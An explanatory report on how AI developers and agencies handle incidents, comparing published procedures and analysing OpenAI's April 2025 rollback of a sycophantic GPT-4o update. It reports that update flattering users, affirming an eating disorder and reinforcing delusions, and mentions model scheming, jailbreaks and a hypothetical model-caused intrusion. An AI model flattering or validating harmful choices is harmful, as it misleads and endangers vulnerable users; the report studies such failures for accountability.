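# How AI developers handle incidents, dangerous users and unintended harm, and where procedures are missing

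## What counts as an AI incident and what handling one involves

AI incident handling is the work that follows when an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it, or helps someone cause it. People have to notice the event, stop it, tell those affected, find the cause and change whatever let it happen. The work may fall to the developer that trained the model, or to the company or public agency that runs it.

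The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, a model plan from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA), describes a hypothetical incident in which a public agency's fraud-detection system wrongly flags 50 legitimate benefits applications as high-risk, and processing stalls. Although the harm is unintended and no attack caused it, the agency still has to halt the automatic step, check the applications by hand and tell the applicants what went wrong.

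### The main terms

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, gives a widely borrowed version of this definition. It lists four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, and property includes an organisation's money and reputation.

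In the benefits case the harm is unintended, meaning that neither the developer nor the user wanted it. A bad actor is a person or group that deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, which is called misuse. The founders of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI harms, wanted one word for both unintended harm and misuse, and chose "incident". *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (AI Incident Database, 2026) explains that "accident" and "malfunction" leave out intended harm, while "hazard" and "vulnerability" do not describe events.

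Misuse also differs from an attack on the AI system itself. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed that US federal guidance separate attacks that compromise an AI system's security, such as the theft of a model, from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. The distinction matters in practice because security teams have long experience with break-ins, but a paying customer who asks a working model to help with a crime hasn't broken in. The response to misuse of this kind begins with the developer deciding what to do about the customer.

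How common each kind of incident is depends on the period studied. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before chatbots were widely used, so the figure is a poor guide to misuse today.

### Whether near misses count

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify a near miss as an "AI hazard", an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, and not as an incident itself. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count near misses as incidents, which they define as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part.

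In one of Atherton and McGregor's examples, a scammer clones a voice and the victim is about to send money when a bank employee steps in. This is an incident in the database but a hazard under the OECD definition. The same is true when a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, Atherton and McGregor usually record nothing, because they count a near miss only when something outside the system prevents the harm. By that rule, there is no entry when a developer's own filter blocks a request for help with a weapon, although the developer might learn a good deal from it.

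The choice affects how many incidents are counted. When coders sorted 100 of the AI Incident Database's older entries, they marked 41 as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear, so a count restricted to realised harm would drop at least those 15. The choice also affects which events are grouped together. The database puts harm that has yet to occur or be detected in a separate category, the "issue", and gives the example of a study in which small alterations to street signs fooled image-recognition software. The OECD's hazard category can include both that study and the robot that a worker stopped in time, so anyone who wants to learn from near misses must separate the events that happened from those that were only possible.

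Laws also differ on whether a reportable incident must involve actual harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the EU's definition covers mainly harm that has occurred, while California's also includes one kind of event that only raises the risk of harm.

Neither public record covers much of what happens inside companies. The database draws on publicly documented allegations, and the OECD's monitor draws on news coverage, which language models sort into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, each event gets the label given to most of its articles, so an event with three articles is recorded as a hazard if two are labelled hazards and one an incident. Neither record includes near misses that a developer catches and never publishes. Sidhu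 and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses.

### Where the procedures came from

The practice of planning incident responses in advance comes from computer security. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) back to 1991. The latest revision (NIST, 2025) makes incident response part of an organisation's ordinary management of cybersecurity risk.

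Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, applied the practice to AI, observing that people often overlooked what to do after a system had done harm. Galinkin named three tasks: keep operations going if possible, find the root cause, and remedy the harm. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, wrote a fuller plan for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Its four stages are preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Their "deployment corrections" are actions a developer can take on a model already in use, from blocking one user or capping the number of requests to removing a capability or shutting the model down. The plan depends on the developer still controlling access to the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer can no longer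 enforce most of these restrictions.

Practice has lagged behind the proposals. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon reported that NIST planned to start work on recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction. In July, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described AI incident response as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and called for standard playbooks and for exercises to clarify who has authority to decide.

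### The steps, and what a written procedure fixes

A written procedure sets out in advance what triggers each step, who is responsible for it, when it is due, and who may pause, stop or restart the system. Virginia ODGA's template is unusually specific about triggers, responsibilities and deadlines.

| Step | Trigger | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A staff member suspects an incident | Whoever notices | Immediately |
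| Judge severity | The warning reaches the system's owner | System owner | 1 hour |
| Escalate | A top severity rating brings in data, security and legal officers | System owner | Immediately |
| Contain | Material harm to citizens, or a continuing risk | System owner, then a response team | 1 hour to stop the system, 4 hours for other measures |
| Notify those affected | Exposed personal data, or a decision resting on wrong AI output | System owner | 48 hours |
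| Investigate | Any incident | System owner, with security staff where needed | 5 business days |
| Report | A breach of the state's data law | Agency and state data officers | 24 hours |
| Change practice | The findings | System owner and response team | 10 business days for fixes, 20 for the review |

Software can detect many incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A procedure that relies on alarms alone would miss many of those or find them late. More sensitive alarms might catch some of them sooner, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms teach staff to ignore alarms.

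Severity levels are harder to define than the table suggests. ODGA rates the benefits case Level 2, the middle of three levels. Yet its sample conditions for Level 1 include significantly inaccurate automated decisions that affect citizens' benefits, and the 50 stalled applications arguably fit. The rating matters because the agency's lawyers and security officer are notified immediately only at Level 1.

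Escalation means passing a warning up to someone with the authority to act on it. O'Brien and colleagues sketch a chain from an analyst to the head of the security operations centre (the team that watches for trouble around the clock), then to the chief information security officer. They add that the plan should cover what happens when the people at the top are unavailable. Microsoft says in its guidance on AI incidents that escalation also requires staff to feel safe raising an alarm.

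Who has the right to decide matters most during containment. Microsoft's rule is to stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel, so somebody has to act before anyone knows the cause. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical incident. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of a model's answers stop matching the questions. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential users, and by five the analysts conclude that it is a hack. While the chief executive and the security chief are asleep, the head of the night team checks the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone. The team discovers only later that the model itself caused the intrusion.

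The night team can act because somebody gave it written permission beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues do not recommend who should hold this authority, which is outside their paper's scope, but they offer a few considerations. Some corrections should happen automatically because a person would be too slow. A company can also share authority, as Toyota does on its production line, where any worker may pull a cord to pause the work. And it can commit to rules in advance, so that nobody argues about them during an emergency.

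Shutting down a model also harms customers who depend on it. Galinkin proposes asking beforehand what the organisation will do instead. Judges can simply go back to working without a discriminatory sentencing tool, but an energy company or an emergency service may need an older model or human operators standing by.

The duty to notify depends on who counts as affected. O'Brien and colleagues focus mainly on the developer's customers and would contact the safety-critical ones first. In the benefits case, the people harmed are applicants, who may never have heard of the developer. ODGA has the agency write to them in plain language about what happened, what the agency is doing and whom to call.

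Investigators then work backwards to find the cause. Galinkin would start with whatever changed since the system last worked acceptably, and check whether the previous version would have caused the same harm. If it would not, engineers can test the components separately to find the one at fault. This needs evidence, so from the first hour ODGA forbids staff to delete logs, prompts or screenshots. Sidhu and colleagues would also keep organisational records, such as who approved a change and how warnings were passed on, because the fault may lie in the organisation.

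Most descriptions of the process put reporting to an authority late, but the deadline for it often comes early. ODGA allows 24 hours to report a breach of the state's data law and five business days to investigate it, so the report is sent before the cause is known. This works if the first notice contains only what people know by then and a fuller account follows.

The last step is to change practice. O'Brien and colleagues want the review to establish why the original risk assessment missed the problem, and a formal process for authorising a model's return. ODGA's template names who may stop a system but not who may restart it. Repairing the system is easier than remedying the harm already done to people. Galinkin treats who owes what to those people as unsettled, and concedes that the scheme assumes an organisation that wants to find and fix its harms.

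### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) aims to distinguish three of these activities, which are easy to confuse. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety findings among developers, researchers and governments, and is not tied to a single event. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority of a particular incident, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the incident, repairing the damage and recovering. For example, a developer that finds a criminal group has used its model to break into a hospital could share information by warning other developers about the group's methods, report the incident by notifying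 a government office, and respond by closing the group's accounts and helping the hospital recover. The developer could share information or report the incident without responding to it.

The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, partly because companies will tell rivals less about a weakness if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report it. It therefore wants narrow, precise definitions of what companies must report, and thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better. This argument has some merit, since a regulator that receives every anomaly may overlook the serious ones. But companies that would have to file the reports could be expected to take this position, and it lets each of them decide which near misses anyone else hears about. The members' sharing agreement, signed in March 2025, is deliberately narrow. It covers exploitable weaknesses,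 threats and dangerous capabilities, so a batch of wrong fraud scores that a clerk caught in time would probably not qualify. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements, but its brief gives no examples.

Its other warning, that a mechanism for receiving reports does not create the capacity to act on them, is harder to dispute. In the benefits case, an applicant might complain through a web form on the first morning. If nobody with power over the scoring system reads the complaints, the agency has received the report but the system goes on flagging people. A law requiring the agency to pass the complaint to a regulator would add a second reader, who may be no better placed to stop the system. The Forum advises organisations to build the response side alongside the reporting duty, with named staff, clear protocols and tested escalation procedures, and to size it for the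 number and severity of incidents they expect.

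## What the leading developers have written down

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have each published a frontier safety policy, which describes how the company plans to keep the risks of its most capable models acceptable. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve developers had adopted one by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies deal mainly with capabilities. A company decides which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and adds protections if a model comes close to having them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, among others.

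Developers need a different kind of document for handling a model that is already doing harm, and until recently few were public. In winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found no information about such a framework at any of them.

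That began to change with California's law on frontier AI, which took effect on January 1, 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Shortly before then, Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it responds to safety incidents. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains in place as a voluntary document. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. One section deals with critical safety incidents, the events that state laws make reportable, and covers detection, triage, investigation, response and external reporting. OpenAI says the framework focuses on specific regulatory obligations.

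Anthropic says that much of its framework grew out of practices it had followed for years, and that putting them into law stops developers from quietly abandoning them. That worry has some basis, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

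But a procedure written to satisfy a law tends to cover only what the law covers, and California's law is narrow. The events developers must report mainly involve catastrophic risk, or stolen or uncontrolled models that kill or injure someone. A wrong medical answer that harmed one patient would probably not qualify. A developer may well have an internal procedure for that case, but this law gives it no reason to publish one.

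### Two surveys of the public record

In an appendix to their July 2026 paper, Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety and security frameworks of eleven developers, including all six companies discussed here. They checked each framework for practices such as reporting channels, bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws), monitoring of users, and routes for staff to escalate a concern. They marked each practice as explicit, absent, or too vague to show how it works.

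About half the developers described a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents. Amazon, for instance, has round-the-clock security centres and protocols for AI safety incidents. OpenAI and Cohere referred to response plans but gave no operational details. Four of the eleven developers had an explicit route for escalation or whistleblowing. Five, including Google DeepMind and Meta, mentioned none, and Meta received no "explicit" mark for any practice.

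Sidhu and colleagues caution that public documents do not show everything a company does internally. Their summaries for Anthropic and OpenAI are also based on the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework, not on the newer compliance documents that contain the incident procedures. For Meta, they summarise the Frontier AI Framework, although Meta had already published a longer one, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The survey therefore probably understates what these three companies had made public by mid-2026. Its categories focus more on detecting problems than on responding to them, and none covers who may stop a model, how quickly, or who tells the people harmed.

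The Future of Life Institute covers incidents more directly. One of the 37 indicators in its index covers serious incident reporting and notices to government, and the events that companies should disclose under it include near misses and scheming by models. The institute considers it good practice to have documented procedures for classifying and escalating incidents, and clear thresholds for mandatory reports. Its staff gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and sent 35 questions to nine companies, five of which replied. This was the first time since the index began that xAI did not reply. The index does not cover Microsoft.

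Seven outside experts then graded the companies on whole domains and decided for themselves how to weigh the items within each one, so no company has a separate grade for incident reporting. Anthropic's B+ and xAI's D are for information sharing, which also covers whether a company publishes its system prompts, what positions it takes on legislation and whether it answered the institute's questions. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

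Under OpenAI's commitments to notify governments, the index records "No policy" and adds that no written requirement exists to notify any outside body. This is easy to misread, because OpenAI was answering a narrower question. The institute had asked what happens when safety tests put a model above the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if the model will never be released. OpenAI's governance framework does have a part on reporting incidents. Still, it is a significant admission that no written rule requires OpenAI to tell anyone outside the company about such a model, since a model that turns out too dangerous to release is close to a near miss.

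### The six companies compared

The table below combines the two surveys with the companies' own statements. "No record" means that none of these sources mentions a public rule on the point, though the company may still have one in another document or internally. No company has said that it lacks any of these incident procedures, so no cell reads "does not exist".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
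|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity levels | Has thresholds for escalation; no record of the levels | Checks whether an event meets the legal definitions of a serious or critical incident | No record | No record | No record, though product teams must triage problems | No record, though crossing a risk threshold sets off an alert |
| Who may stop a system | Has response leads and on-call staff; no record of who may order a stop | Has an AI Incident Commander; no record of the commander's powers | Unclear which body could halt deployment without top executives | No record | Plans for crisis managers; no record of their powers | No record |
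| Deadlines | No record | The legal deadlines for reports to authorities | No record | No record | No record | No record |
| Notice to affected outsiders | No record | No record | No record | Updates a public report after a major incident; no record of direct notice | No record | No record |
| Notice to government | Framework covers external reporting of critical safety incidents | Reports incidents where the law requires it | Aims to share information about dangerous models; no record for incidents | Shares summaries of internal-use risk "as appropriate"; no record for incidents | No record | No record |
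| Near misses | No record | No record | No record | No record | No record | No record |
| Drills | Reports a real rollback but no drill | Reports no drill | Left the question blank | Left the question blank | Outside the index | Did not return the survey |

Anthropic's procedure is the most complete on the public record. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, staff identify "AI Events" through several channels and decide whether each one meets a legal definition. They notify the AI Incident Commander and assemble a response team that includes subject experts. The company then reports to the authorities within the legal deadlines, which apply only to reporting. Virginia's template also sets a time limit for containing an incident, but neither survey records such a limit at any of the six companies.

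The record is weakest on who has the authority to make decisions. These surveys don't show whether anyone below senior leadership at the six companies may shut down a model without asking permission, as the night team could in O'Brien and colleagues' example. The institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a breach of the company's risk thresholds to a decision about deployment, so a breach might not oblige anyone to act. The institute also wants OpenAI's leadership to give up its power to overrule the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

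OpenAI told the institute that it can roll a model back worldwide or restrict what the model can do, and that it rolled back GPT-4o in 2025 after an update made the model overly flattering. It also reported formal plans for AI safety incidents, with response leads and on-call rotations. The index predates OpenAI's new escalation protocol, which followed the intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

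On drills, the index allows a direct comparison, because the institute asked every company the same question. It listed five elements of emergency response:

- a tested ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours
- a tested ability to restrict a model's capabilities worldwide
- at least one full live drill in the past year
- a written plan with a trigger for emergency response, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
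- round-the-clock contacts with government agencies for specific risks

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose "Other" instead of ticking any of the five. OpenAI described its programme in general terms, and Anthropic supplied links to its policies. Z.ai, a Chinese developer with no published safety framework and an overall grade of D-, was the only company to tick everything. The institute had no way to check Z.ai's answer, and ticking a box takes no effort. Still, published documents are an imperfect guide to a company's preparations, because a company can hold drills without publishing a framework or publish a long framework that nobody has rehearsed.

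Most arrangements that involve outsiders bring information into the company. Anthropic has a form for security flaws, a bug bounty programme and an email address where users can report safety problems. Its staff can use an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses, a general forum for concerns, or an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of the scaling policy. Microsoft requires its product teams to have a repeatable process for collecting and triaging feedback, according to Sidhu and colleagues, and accepts anonymous reports through its security portal. These channels help a company notice an incident, but they don't alert people who don't know a model has harmed them, such as the benefits applicants in Virginia's example. Meta's promise to update a public report after a major incident comes closest to doing so, but an applicant would have to know that the report existed.

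Commitments to notify governments are more developed, although two of them concern models rather than incidents. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level, its term for a danger threshold, and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This is useful because it could apply before anything has gone wrong, but it does not oblige the company to report an event. Meta's commitment covers assessments of the risk from using its models internally. The institute found no information on xAI notifying governments, even though xAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which includes incident reporting.

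Neither survey records a rule on near misses at any of the six companies. Anthropic's emergency channel might receive reports of some, since it covers potential harm. Otherwise, the closest thing to a public record is the reports some companies publish on misuse they have disrupted. The institute lists nine from OpenAI between February 2024 and February 2026, three from Anthropic in 2025 and one from Google in January 2025. These reports can be detailed, covering the groups involved, their methods and the number of accounts closed. But the companies choose which cases to include, and the cases concern bad actors. There is no equivalent series on cases where a model nearly caused unintended harm.

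### What the companies tell each other

Under the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary sharing agreement of March 2025, the companies may tell their competitors some of what they do not publish. All the companies in the table except xAI belong to the Forum, along with Amazon.

The agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data. Threats, as the Forum defines them, involve unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them, and information about them includes likely attackers and their methods. Capabilities of concern are those that could do large-scale harm to society, for example by helping someone to make a biological weapon or by operating autonomously.

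Because the members compete, the agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. If one member reports a new jailbreak, another may test its own models against it, generate training data to defend against it, or add countermeasures to its incident response plan. Using the information to build a more capable product would fall outside the list. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

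These limits make it easier for a company to be candid with its rivals, but they leave out much of incident handling. Suppose a developer closes the account of a customer who has been using a chatbot to help plan an attack on people, and the customer then opens an account with a competitor. The developer could report a jailbreak if the customer used one, but if the chatbot simply answered ordinary questions, the customer didn't break into or manipulate a model, and the definition of a threat does not clearly cover the case. A member might read "potential threat actors" more broadly, but the definition doesn't require it to.

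Governments and non-member developers are also outside the exchange. The Forum says it is working to bring in other frontier companies and to explore sharing with government partners. It describes incident response as a permitted use, but only in the sense of improving plans in advance. During an emergency, a member would still depend on its own staff and whatever outside help it had arranged.

Outsiders also can't easily judge how well the agreement works. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had successfully shared information of the kinds covered. The Future of Life Institute noted that the announcement did not identify the firms involved or the types of incident they had shared. Someone harmed by a flaw in one company's model cannot find out whether that company had already heard about the flaw from another.

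### Outside assessors inside the companies

The table has gaps partly because both surveys depend on what companies choose to disclose. Outside assessors can see more, but the terms they work under determine how much of it becomes public.

Until recently, outside assessors mostly tested models before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that these testers could publish independently after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. OpenAI decided what went into its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Some government testers preferred to keep their full findings private. METR published its findings on one OpenAI model and stated that the company's review had not changed their conclusions or tone. Google DeepMind published high-level summaries of outside tests and had the final say over their content. These arrangements let testers learn a lot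 about a model but gave them little chance to see how the company handled an incident after release.

In autumn 2026 two developers went further. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors, each within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

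These assessors have access comparable to that of bank examiners, but a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, while the assessors are there because the company agreed to let them in.

A right to ask for delay also matters more for incidents than for ordinary research. A paper on how a model reasons loses little by appearing two months late, but a warning that a company has failed to contain a fault may be useless by then. Delay can be justified, for instance if publishing would reveal a weakness that nobody has fixed. Confidentiality will be harder to handle when the confidential detail is the failure itself, such as a warning that staff ignored or an executive's decision not to stop a system. Redacting that detail could leave an accurate account of the model with little information about the company.

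How much this reveals about incident handling will depend on what the assessors examine. METR is the only one of the four with embedded access at both companies, so it is well placed to compare how the two respond to similar events, within the limits set by each agreement's scope and the redactions.

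## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. No embedded assessor observed the incident, but outsiders can follow it fairly closely through published accounts. OpenAI explained what happened in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and then in a longer review on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) described much of what happened inside the company in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

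The update caused unintended harm in ordinary use through sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and got them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

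### From the first tests to the rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. To update it, OpenAI had the model write answers, scored them with several reward signals, and adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

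In March, before the update, chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but was not yet searching conversations for users in distress.

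Meanwhile, engineers were building many candidate versions of the April update. They picked the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and tried them on a small number of users. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH by hand in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A team member told the reporters that HH felt off.

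Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy internally but did not name it in their formal feedback. The difference matters because managers can set aside vague unease more easily than a named fault, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

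OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Altman posted that it had improved intelligence and personality, and users immediately began complaining about the flattery. By Sunday, the company had decided to return to the previous version. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. It started the full rollback on Monday, April 28, and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

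OpenAI contained the fault sensibly, with a quick partial fix followed by a complete one. It removed the update five days after first rolling it out, which is fast for a problem it had no test for. But the rollback alone took 24 hours, twice the 12-hour benchmark that the Future of Life Institute later used for emergency rollbacks.

OpenAI's published review was better than its first post, in which the company mainly blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), an independent developer who had called the first post "relatively thin", compared the longer review to a good postmortem of a service outage. In the review, OpenAI gives dates, describes each kind of test and admits that the decision to launch was wrong.

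### Why the testers' doubts did not stop the launch

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before a release, and they did not carry equal weight.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | HH was among the highest-scoring candidates | A failure could block the launch |
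| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Counted in favour |
| Trials with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it | Decisive in favour |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Slightly off | Considered, then overruled |
| Tests for sycophancy | Not yet part of the release process | None | None |

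The checks that could block a launch mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, which can harm ordinary users, but it used those results more to track overall progress than to block a release. An overly agreeable model could therefore pass all the formal launch checks.

The user trials were a poor substitute for the judgement of the expert testers, which OpenAI set aside because it was subjective. The trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had just trained the model on the same kind of rating, so the model would be expected to do well. The trials could show that people enjoyed the flattery, but not whether it was good for them. Only the expert testers were judging the model by a standard other than user approval.

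OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, and OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, though it had not yet made this research part of its release process.

It is less clear who made the decision. OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch the model", without naming a person or committee. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not identify who made the final decision. If OpenAI had written rules about who could approve such releases, they evidently gave no veto to the team responsible for noticing this kind of fault.

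OpenAI's choice had some merit at the time. A company that held back every update because a few testers disliked its tone would release very little, and the numbers for HH were all favorable. But OpenAI could have held the update for a few days, had the testers write down what bothered them, and then checked HH against the Model Spec. It could also have released HH to a larger group before giving it to everyone.

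### What OpenAI promised and what it kept

In the May review, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when user trials looked good. This was its most important commitment, since it would have given the April testers' doubts formal weight. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

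Later documents show that OpenAI at least expanded its testing. In October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, it announced that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. GPT-5 had by then replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, and an addendum to its system card compares the August and October versions of the default model on new tests of this kind. Ten months later, OpenAI was still publishing mental health results, in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, and had added tests for users under 18. It ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way. Publishing a separate safety document for a routine update also fits OpenAI's promise to explain smaller releases.

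These tests check for somewhat different problems from the April fault. The emotional reliance test, for example, uses a language model to check whether an answer breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence, so excessive praise for a bad business plan would probably pass. A published score shows only that OpenAI ran the test, not what happens after a bad result or whether a tester's unease can now delay a release when all the metrics look good. Outsiders can therefore see evidence of the promised testing, but the promise about blocking launches is much harder for them to check.

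The commercial pressure also continued. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users found it cold. In October 2025 Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Daily return visits were also one of the measures on which HH had done well.

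### What the withdrawal left undone

OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. Altman had publicly described "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. *Rolling Stone* had described people whose delusions ChatGPT reinforced, and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical reading of OpenAI's review, notes that this had been going on for some time before HH made it much worse.

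A rollback also does not retract answers that people have already received. Someone who asked ChatGPT on the Saturday whether to leave a job or confront a relative, and got enthusiastic encouragement, might have received a more cautious answer on Tuesday, but had no particular reason to ask again.

OpenAI published two blog posts about the update but mentioned no attempt in either to identify or contact users it might have harmed. Anyone who read the posts could learn about the fault, but a blog post is a weak form of notice for a product that 500 million people were using each week, and weakest for a person who had come to trust the chatbot more than anyone else. Virginia's template, by contrast, calls for a letter to the people affected.

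OpenAI knew when the faulty version had been running, so it could easily have shown a short message to everyone who used ChatGPT on those days, advising them to reconsider any serious advice they had received. Finding the people in real danger would have been much harder, because OpenAI would have had to search private conversations for signs of distress, intruding on users' privacy and raising many false alarms. The company later began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. After releasing GPT-5, it also analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate covers all causes, so it does not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

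In a consumer product recall, the seller tries to reach buyers, and in the United States the Consumer Product Safety Commission coordinates the effort, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes. A rollback can remove the faulty version from every customer in about a day, which a recall of toasters or cots can't do. But a rollback has no built-in step for warning people who have already used the product, or for remedying any harm.

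In December 2025 the Connecticut Attorney General joined a coalition of state attorneys general that wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asking for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. A summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), also lists staff training. MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* reports that the coalition wanted companies to "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" who had been exposed to harmful sycophantic or delusional answers, a demand that public blog posts like OpenAI's would not meet.

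### What the lawsuits allege about warnings

The lawsuits over ChatGPT concern much more than the April update. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, according to their law firm, Edelson (2026). Their son had died by suicide on April 11, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. HH was released two weeks later, so neither the update nor its withdrawal could have affected his death. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

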